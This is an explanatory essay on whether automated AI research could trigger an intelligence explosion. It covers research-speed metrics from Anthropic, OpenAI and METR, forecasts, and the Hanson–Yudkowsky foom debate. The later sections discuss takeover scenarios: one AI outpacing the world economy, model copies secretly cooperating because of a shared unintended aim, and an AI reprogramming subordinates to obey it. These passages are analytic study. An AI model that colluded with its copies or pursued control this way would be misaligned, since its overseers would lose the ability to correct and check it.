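In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the standard model overestimates how much large workforces can achieve, even when chips are plentiful. Two factories doing the same thing can make twice as many cars as one, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, install and test several rounds of changes.

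He therefore adds a second limit to the model. Useful effort depends on the amount of research labour or on the methods for coordinating it, whichever is scarcer. If coordination improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it improves more slowly than the technology, automation may lead to faster exponential growth without further acceleration. In that case, as in Tadepalli's model, an r above 1 would not be enough for an explosion.

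Trammell expects automation to produce a large jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, because automated researchers can share knowledge easily. But they also tend to think alike, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. Developers could train automated researchers to think differently from one another, perhaps more so than people do.

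A METR test provides limited evidence of how quickly current agents run out of useful things to do. The agents tried to make NanoGPT, a small language model, train faster. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues think the agents quickly found all the easy improvements. The result comes from a single run on one small model, and METR published it in July, before the current leading models were released.

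### Three months of training

Some steps in AI research have to happen in order, and the longest is usually the training run, which takes three months or more for a leading model. Each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the previous one, so extra chips can speed up training only up to a point.

In Chan and colleagues' projection, the third doubling of efficiency already takes less than three months. Once progress is ten times as fast, software would become about 100 times as efficient during a three-month training run. A company that waited out those three months before starting could train the same model in less than a day.

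The obvious response is to shorten training runs. Cutting a run from three months to nine days on the same chips leaves a tenth of the computing, so efficiency must double about 3.3 times to make up for it. In the projection, these doublings take about 11 months at the start but five weeks once progress is ten times as fast. Shorter runs therefore become more practical as progress speeds up, but a company that uses an efficiency gain to shorten a run can't also use that gain to improve the model.

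Chan and colleagues also mention that developers could keep improving an existing model through post-training, without repeating the long first stage of training. They know of no direct evidence about how much this could improve a model.

### How close AI is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking how much each improvement in AI helps researchers now. They want to know when AI progress would accelerate by itself, without any more staff or chips. Their calculation has three steps:

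1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, so r is about 1.
2. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI.
3. For progress to accelerate, those 4.5 points must therefore more than double research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 8 points higher than Fable 5.1. To meet this standard, it would have to make Anthropic's research about three times as productive as it was with Fable 5.1.

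To see whether past models met the standard of 15% per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% per point, well short of the standard, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain.

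Even 9% may be too high, because a fourfold gain in engineers' output raises research output by less than fourfold. If labour is a third of research effort and chips are the rest, the figure falls to about 3%. The threshold is also uncertain, and would be about 8% if r were 1.9 instead of 1. The calculation is therefore fairly good evidence that AI progress had not become self-sustaining by the time of Opus 4.8, but it doesn't show how long that will remain true. The benefit per point has been rising; for example, the gain in research productivity from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was much larger than the gain from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

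### Experiments that would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much they improve an algorithm. This would directly test whether researchers can replace chips, which Whitfill and Wu had to infer from prices. But the amount of computing power per researcher would have to vary widely. In the table of σ values above, doubling the number of researchers raises total effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if it is 2.58, a difference that a small experiment could easily miss. With 100 times as many researchers, effort would double if σ is 0.5 and rise 35-fold if it is 2.58.

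Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in experiments, because a company could run 100 times as many agents but could not hire 100 times as many people. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both. The answers would help to show how much each input matters now, but would reveal little about a workforce of millions, because the question covers only a doubling.

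Trammell would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem and the same amount of time. Every group would have to start from the same point. Otherwise, a large group might look unproductive only because earlier groups had already found the easy improvements. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how many more agents could work usefully together.

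To test whether small experiments are a good enough guide, one team could choose algorithms using only small models while another used models of nearly full size. A company would then train a large model with each team's choices. If the two large models performed about equally well, a shortage of chips would be much less of an obstacle. Ho and Whitfill point out that few organisations could afford to train the large models.

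Another experiment would train old and new algorithms on both old and new data, to measure how much progress came from better algorithms and how much from better data. If most of it came from data, AI researchers might not be able to sustain it with new algorithms alone. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that they could first invent algorithms that need much less data, so a data shortage would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. AI might also produce better data, for example by checking and filtering text or designing new training tasks.

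AI companies already have some of the missing evidence, so getting it requires no experiment. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on running AI systems that do research, and very little on the size of training runs since 2024. Calculating r requires both. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures.

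## What AI companies measure and what forecasters expect

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. The growth claim depends on how much sooner a better model arrives because of that work, which is harder to measure than the amount of work.

### Anthropic's figures

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved and added to its shared codebase. Anthropic measures this share in lines of code, and credits Claude only with lines it can trace to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

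The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers type no more than they did in 2024, people write at most an eighth of the code. If people had typed 20% of it, each engineer would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024 (0.2 × 8 = 1.6), which is hard to believe. People did not type all the untraced lines, because those lines include automatically generated code and Anthropic's tracing has gaps.

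Between March and August 2026, the share of research work, including programming, that Claude did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. As Anthropic warns, these speed-ups depend on how slow the original program is, so they don't mean that Claude can make the company's real training runs 52 times as fast.

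Claude does less well at deciding what to try next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. In 64% of cases, another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At these rates, Claude would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers made the wrong choice more than about two thirds of the time.

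In one open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

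Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited Anthropic's figures and that the company published them days after filing to go public. Investors would welcome news that its staff had become several times as productive.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

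OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, whether or not the agent makes progress. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI sells these agents, so the figure also helps it market them.

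At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since records began in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power by then. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in an internal support channel, apparently because agents were solving their technical problems. High-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

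OpenAI doesn't estimate a speed-up from these measures. It expects overall progress to lag behind them, because the tasks that agents do worst will take up more of researchers' time and computing power will remain scarce.

### Why a share is not a speed-up

Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day. Claude now writes 80 of them, and she spends the time she saves checking its work. Claude's share is 80%, but their combined output is still 100 lines. If she kept writing 100 lines herself while Claude added 400, its share would also be 80%, but their combined output would be five times as high. She would be five times as productive only if the extra lines were worth as much as her own.

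Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. In his simplest model, a researcher's output is

Y = C^β · N^(1−β),

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, such as thinking and writing, and β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and N stays the same, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

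This model makes an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, but Kwa found that the assumption hardly matters. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time on coding once it gets faster, so coding must have become far faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they will spend more time on coding, so a smaller speedup is enough. In the table, σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work.

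| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The result depends much more on what the new code is worth. AI may use more lines than a person to do the same thing. From earlier METR data, Kwa made a rough guess that AI-assisted code is 1.83 times as long. Eight times as many lines would then be equivalent to only about 4.4 times as much human-written code. If AI also helps least with the most important code, researchers' output would rise by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1. Longer code probably isn't the main explanation for the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code when code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, and output still rose to 5.8 and then 8 times that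 old level in the next two quarters.

People also ask for programs they would never have bothered to write, such as one that diagrams all the tasks in a project. Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 after allowing for such problems. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Progress rises by less than researchers' output, because research also needs chips. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who suggests that progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, 2.8 times the labour with the same chips gives 1.77 times the progress, and doubling progress would take about 3.5 times the labour.

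### Programmers' estimates of their own speed

Programmers can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

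The trial is weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable. In newer data that METR (2026) had by February, developers from the first trial seemed to take 18% less time with AI, but the range of plausible results ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took only about 4% less time. These figures probably understate the time saved, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI may have helped most with those. Kwa writes that this preference eventually made a randomised trial impossible.

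Researchers have therefore had to rely more on surveys. In May, METR (2026) asked people about speed and value separately, since AI might help someone do an unneeded job ten times faster. According to Kwa, respondents reported an average gain of around twofold.

In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, on one natural reading, a fourfold gain means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having technical staff who, without AI, did all their work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, *My picture of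 the present in AI* had estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast.

METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its number of respondents and the wording and coarseness of its questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR later examined Anthropic's progress directly. Its staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, staff numbers and AI use, but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice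 as Fast* (2026).

The public part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. METR looked at how quickly scores rose over time, and could date a model that Anthropic never released by when most employees got access. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The claim of about two years' progress in one year comes from this ratio.

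| Basis of the estimate | New pace divided by old pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the wider range comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of the alternative distributions fit the data about equally well. The comparison also depends on the scale being linear. If each recent point represented three quarters as much progress as an earlier one, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.4.

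METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but other possible causes were harder to separate, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about them. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said that AI had made it worth trying many ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to program. METR concluded that other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but subjectively estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October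 2026.

If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it accounts for less than 80% of total progress. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2. AI contributed 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without it would have been 1.2, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). The figure would be about 1.2 if the pace had risen to 1.3, and about 2.1 if it had risen to 3. These figures exclude any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

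Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it, but not what it was. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. He also said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much.

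### A threshold at twice the pace

Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI has doubled the speed of research. This gives the company a reason to prefer an estimate below that threshold, although its share sale gave it a reason to prefer a high one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company told the public in August that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

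Brinsa describes a private version of the same report in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

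### The case that nothing has changed

Sceptics can accept Anthropic's scores and still doubt that progress has sped up. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted the scores to the public Epoch scale to compare Anthropic's models with OpenAI's and Google's. On that scale, Mythos Preview appeared to be on the existing trend, whereas on Anthropic's own index it had looked like six months of progress in 2.2 months. A commenter on Todd's blog points out that both charts use the same underlying scores. The jump could therefore mean that Anthropic had caught up with its rivals, rather than that AI in general was improving faster.

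AI also seemed to help researchers too little to have caused the jump. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an internal survey in which only one of 18 researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

The best reply uses unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the usual pace before and after. If so, later models should have improved at the old rate, and adding them should have lowered the estimated speed-up. Instead, the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included recent unreleased models. This is good evidence against a single jump at Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why the estimate is only 1.4 when METR includes other companies.

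A lasting acceleration could also have causes other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures, starting around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no change. A new training method apparently sped up progress on some tasks, and people could have invented it without help from AI.

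Anthropic's evidence from task lengths has a similar weakness. The company says the length of task that models can complete now doubles every four months, rather than every seven months as before. Its three example models managed tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. Task length therefore doubled about 4.5 times in the first year but only 3 times in the second. Both years were faster than the older trend, but these examples don't show the pace increasing as AI took over more of the work.

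### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes this argument from METR's estimate. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. Her calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If better algorithms used to provide half of it and growth in compute hasn't changed, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If they used to provide two thirds, 2.5 times is enough.
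2. Better algorithms take both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's estimate, Cotra uses a speed-up of two to three times, which requires four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra guesses, the gain must be about tenfold.

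Greenblatt's formula gave a much lower answer, 3.5 times the labour to double the pace, because it leaves out the first and third steps. Cotra's figure is close to the result of informal polls in October, in which Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR considered the polls very loose evidence. If staff overestimate their speed, as the programmers did in 2025, the match may be a coincidence.

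Cotra warns that if faster research keeps producing better AI researchers, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

A doubled pace doesn't by itself mean that progress will keep accelerating. Cotra reasons that a tenfold gain in labour is only enough to maintain a twofold gain in pace. Whether AI can push the pace higher depends on how much each new model adds to research, and the estimates for models up to Claude Opus 4.8 were below the level needed for self-sustaining growth.

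### What forecasters expect

People close to AI research took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously before METR measured any acceleration. In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers.

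The companies' researchers see more unpublished evidence, but they also have careers and often shares that depend on rapid progress. The 25 were not a random sample, so we can't infer from the numbers what AI researchers in general believe. Interviews are better for finding out why people disagree. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of the best programming and research systems for internal use. This would matter to outside forecasters because unreleased models can change the estimated pace, as METR found.

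The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its dates much closer five days after METR published its assessment. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) attributes the change mainly to an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Previously, even the forecaster who expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers soonest gave only even odds that it would happen before 2029. All of the project's forecasters now expect it in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially.

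The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

| Who, and when | What AI must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
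| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Panel's experts, April–May 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Panel's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |

The first and third rows differ by more than twenty years, partly because they cover different milestones. AI research is one occupation, with plentiful data and experiments that often give quick results. The panel's milestone requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single profession that is hard for AI could delay it by many years. If AI had a 95% chance of reaching the standard in each of 100 occupations by some date, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 0.6% chance of reaching it in all of them. Real chances aren't independent, since a better model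 usually improves at many jobs at once, but requiring success in every occupation still makes the milestone hard to reach.

The panel also answered on the assumption that AI would reach the milestone this century. If a panelist sees a 20% chance that it won't, her overall date for even odds is later than her answer. It is the year by which she thinks the milestone is 62.5% likely under that assumption. This adjustment widens the gap between the forecasts. The AI Futures forecast also leaves out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, and including it would make the dates later.

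Timing explains some of the remaining difference. The panel answered before most of this year's mathematical results and six months before METR's assessment. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Many panelists might now give earlier dates too.

The forecasters' methods also differ. The panel's dates are medians of many people's judgements, while the AI Futures forecast comes from a small group who think the speed-up at one company is strong evidence of what comes next. Mowshowitz quotes Todd, who used the simpler method of extrapolating Anthropic's internal data on automation. Todd concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

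Such extrapolations depend on the shape of the curve. The share of research that Claude does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. If it keeps growing by five points a month, it will reach 100% in about November 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two figures passes 90% in January 2027. Both projections assume that the last tasks won't be unusually hard to automate.

The table's second row, beating top experts at virtually all tasks, is harder to reconcile with the panel's dates because it is roughly as demanding as the panel's milestone. AI Futures gives it a substantial chance of happening within about a year, while the panel's medians are more than twenty years away. AI Futures seems to expect AI to master other fields soon after AI research is automated. A forecaster who expects slower learning in fields with little data could accept the AI Futures date for automating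 AI research and still expect mastery of the other fields only in the 2040s.

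## Whether the gains would gather in one system

Computers helped engineers design better computers throughout the late twentieth century, but no computer company outproduced the rest of the world. Companies sold their machines, hired each other's staff and copied each other's ideas, so the gains spread. AI could speed up research in the same way without putting any one AI far ahead. The original argument that a single AI would outthink everybody holds only if the gains stay in one system.

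### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog in late 2008 about whether the gains would gather in one system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, later published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI quickly improving itself, perhaps within weeks or hours, until it is far smarter than anything else. Yudkowsky thought this was likely. Most of his critics doubted the speed, but Hanson mainly doubted that the gains would stay in one system.

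Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that improves a set of tools that help to build one another. The company keeps its improvements secret until it can undercut most of the world's industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw early on that computer tools could help people make better computer tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and finding them usually takes a large community of builders and users.

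Hanson expected AI to develop the same way, with many projects sharing standards, trading parts and copying whatever worked. As in his betterness parody, he doubted that one theory could improve everything at once. He compared a mind to a city, which works well because people have got many details right. He calculated that twenty insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, would improve it about a millionfold. He thought even this would be far too little for a foom, and he saw little evidence that such a series of insights existed.

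Yudkowsky thought each insight would make others easier to find, much as calculus made a whole range of physics problems easier. An AI that understood AI theory as well as its designers could use each insight to find the next. He expected the gains to stay within one system because AI projects in 2008 had incompatible designs. Even two AIs running the same code would form their own concepts of, for example, an apple, so neither could simply copy the other's thoughts. Selling an improvement to an AI with different code would be harder still. He made an exception for AIs deliberately built as a family to exchange what they learned, which is roughly what happens when copies of a model train together.

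But sharing among AIs wouldn't necessarily help people. Yudkowsky compared humans to a country "that no one can invest in", because nobody can install new code in a human brain. He thought his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson replied that other people who noticed the AI after one year would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but had been done before.

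### How their predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, looks for predictions that events have since tested. These are the clearest:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-written database of common sense, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Leading models don't need it |
| Would simulated human brains come before other AI? | Slightly more likely than not | Probably not | Other AI came first |
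| Would AI projects easily share content and improvements? | Yes, as designs converged | No | They share a great deal |
| What would matter most for progress? | Computing power and accumulated content | Algorithms | Better algorithms needed vastly more computing power |

The review gives Hanson a slightly better record overall. Most developers now use the transformer, so an improvement to it can help with text, images and speech. Engineers can combine two models with the same design and similar training by averaging their weights. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps from 1996. Companies have instead spent enormous sums on data centres, which makes it hard for a small team to overtake them in secret.

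Yudkowsky thought an AI could not do biology research as well as a person unless it could also learn many other jobs. He understood Hanson to expect specialised AIs that could match a human only as a group. Yudkowsky was right about breadth, since the leading models are now generalists, but several companies have such a model.

The two men also disagreed about how many big insights AI needed. Yudkowsky once put the number at about ten. The transformer looks like one, since it accounts for a large part of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could trace. A big insight gives its discoverer a lasting lead only if the discoverer keeps it secret, but Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Google's competitors adopted it.

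Companies may become more secretive as research becomes more valuable. Most of the researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed expected companies to keep more of the best systems in-house. Hanson's predictions succeeded in years when people published their methods, so that success is weaker evidence about the next few years.

### A design that nobody has found yet

Some people still expect one project to suddenly pull far ahead of the others. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes says he doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent. He expects somebody to discover a different design that learns more like the brain does. He points out that one brain design was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets. He guesses that developers could train such an AI on about one gaming graphics card, and that getting from an unimpressive system to a superintelligent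 one would take no more than 30 person-years of research.

If he is right, a small team could get far ahead before anyone else noticed. But he also expects that tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI once the method was known, so the discoverer would have to act quickly or keep the method secret. The brain is evidence that a very efficient design is possible, but not that a few people could finish one so quickly.

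Byrnes compares the missing design to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which might be simple even though nobody had found it. Claude has since helped prove the hypothesis. Language models might also help find a better design for AI, although Byrnes expects them to be no more than useful tools. Several companies have models of similar ability, so two or more of them might find the design at about the same time.

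### Intelligence outside the head

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that an intelligence explosion was impossible because a brain is only one part of an intelligent system. The rest includes the body, other people and culture, according to his summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet thought our surroundings now limit us more than our brains do, so a much better brain wouldn't get far by itself. One of his examples was children who grow up without human company and never fully learn language.

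In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky argued that human brains evolved in the company of other people and so may need company to develop properly, just as the visual part of the brain needs light. He argued that this need doesn't tell us how much of our intelligence is stored in culture. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days taught itself to play Go far better than any human, without studying human games. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can play millions of games against itself and the winner is always clear.

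A simpler reply to Chollet is that if much of our intelligence lies in books, tools and institutions, AI can use those too. But every developer can use these resources, so they don't explain why one AI would get ahead of the others.

Tomasik thinks a gradual takeoff, in which AI changes many parts of society together, is more likely than a sudden one. Almost all past progress in AI came in small steps, and in his experience data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. He finds especially convincing J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI trying to become a world power just by improving itself would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, with all their factories and natural resources. It would do better to specialise, sell its services and buy what it needed, and its customers would then share in the gains.

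A gradual start could still end with one AI in charge. Tomasik considers this plausible in the long run, because a computer could reprogram its subordinates to want to obey it. Human rulers can't do this, so they always risk a rebellion.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give the boldest recent version of the social view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*. They think the picture of one giant mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and say that intelligence will grow "like a city", the comparison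 Hanson had used.

They also report a study of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. As the models worked through hard problems, they produced something like a debate, questioning and correcting their own reasoning from different points of view. Encouraging this made their answers more accurate. Developers hadn't trained the models to debate, yet the debating increased when they rewarded a model only for getting the right answer.

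This is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but it weakens the case against a single dominant AI. If one model can hold a useful debate with itself, a company doesn't need outsiders to get that benefit. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and combine the results. All of those agents could belong to one company.

### When copies count as one AI

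Suppose a company runs ten million copies of its best model. Some propose ideas, others look for mistakes, and others decide which projects to continue. The copies would form a society, but together they might still outthink everyone else. Yudkowsky told Chollet that it hardly matters whether we call such a system a hundred agents or one, as long as its behaviour is coherent and directed at a goal.

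Copies of a model don't always act together. Opposing law firms in a case could both use Claude, and each copy would try to help defeat the other's client. The next day, the same two copies might work together on Anthropic's research. For this argument, copies should therefore count as one AI when they follow a common plan and share what they learn. OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents met this standard for 88 hours. The copies that serve millions of separate customers don't meet it, unless they secretly cooperate because training gave them all the same unintended aim.

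Human researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, which is one of the leaks Hanson relied on. A company of copies would lose fewer ideas this way, because copies don't change jobs. But a thief who stole the model's file could run the entire workforce on other computers.

### How a four-month lead could grow

Suppose one AI developer is four months ahead of another, and AI then makes the leader's research ten times as fast. A "month of progress" here means what either company achieved in a month before the speedup. Over the next year, the leader makes 120 months of progress and the follower makes 12, so the gap grows from 4 to 112 months. The table shows how much smaller the gap would be if the follower could copy the leader's work or speed up too.

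| What happens to the follower | Gap after a year, in months of progress |
|---|---|
| It copies nothing and doesn't speed up | 112 |
| It gets all the leader's methods six months late | 60 |
| It gets half of the leader's extra progress immediately | 58 |
| It speeds up tenfold when it reaches the level at which the leader did | 40 |
| It gets all the leader's methods one month late | 10 |
| It speeds up tenfold at the same time as the leader | 4 |

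The follower needs four months to reach the level at which the leader's research sped up. In that time, the leader makes another 40 months of progress at the old pace, which produces the 40-month gap. Both companies then move at the same speed, so the follower stays four months behind by the calendar, as it was at the start. But each month now brings ten times as much progress, so the same four-month lead can matter much more.

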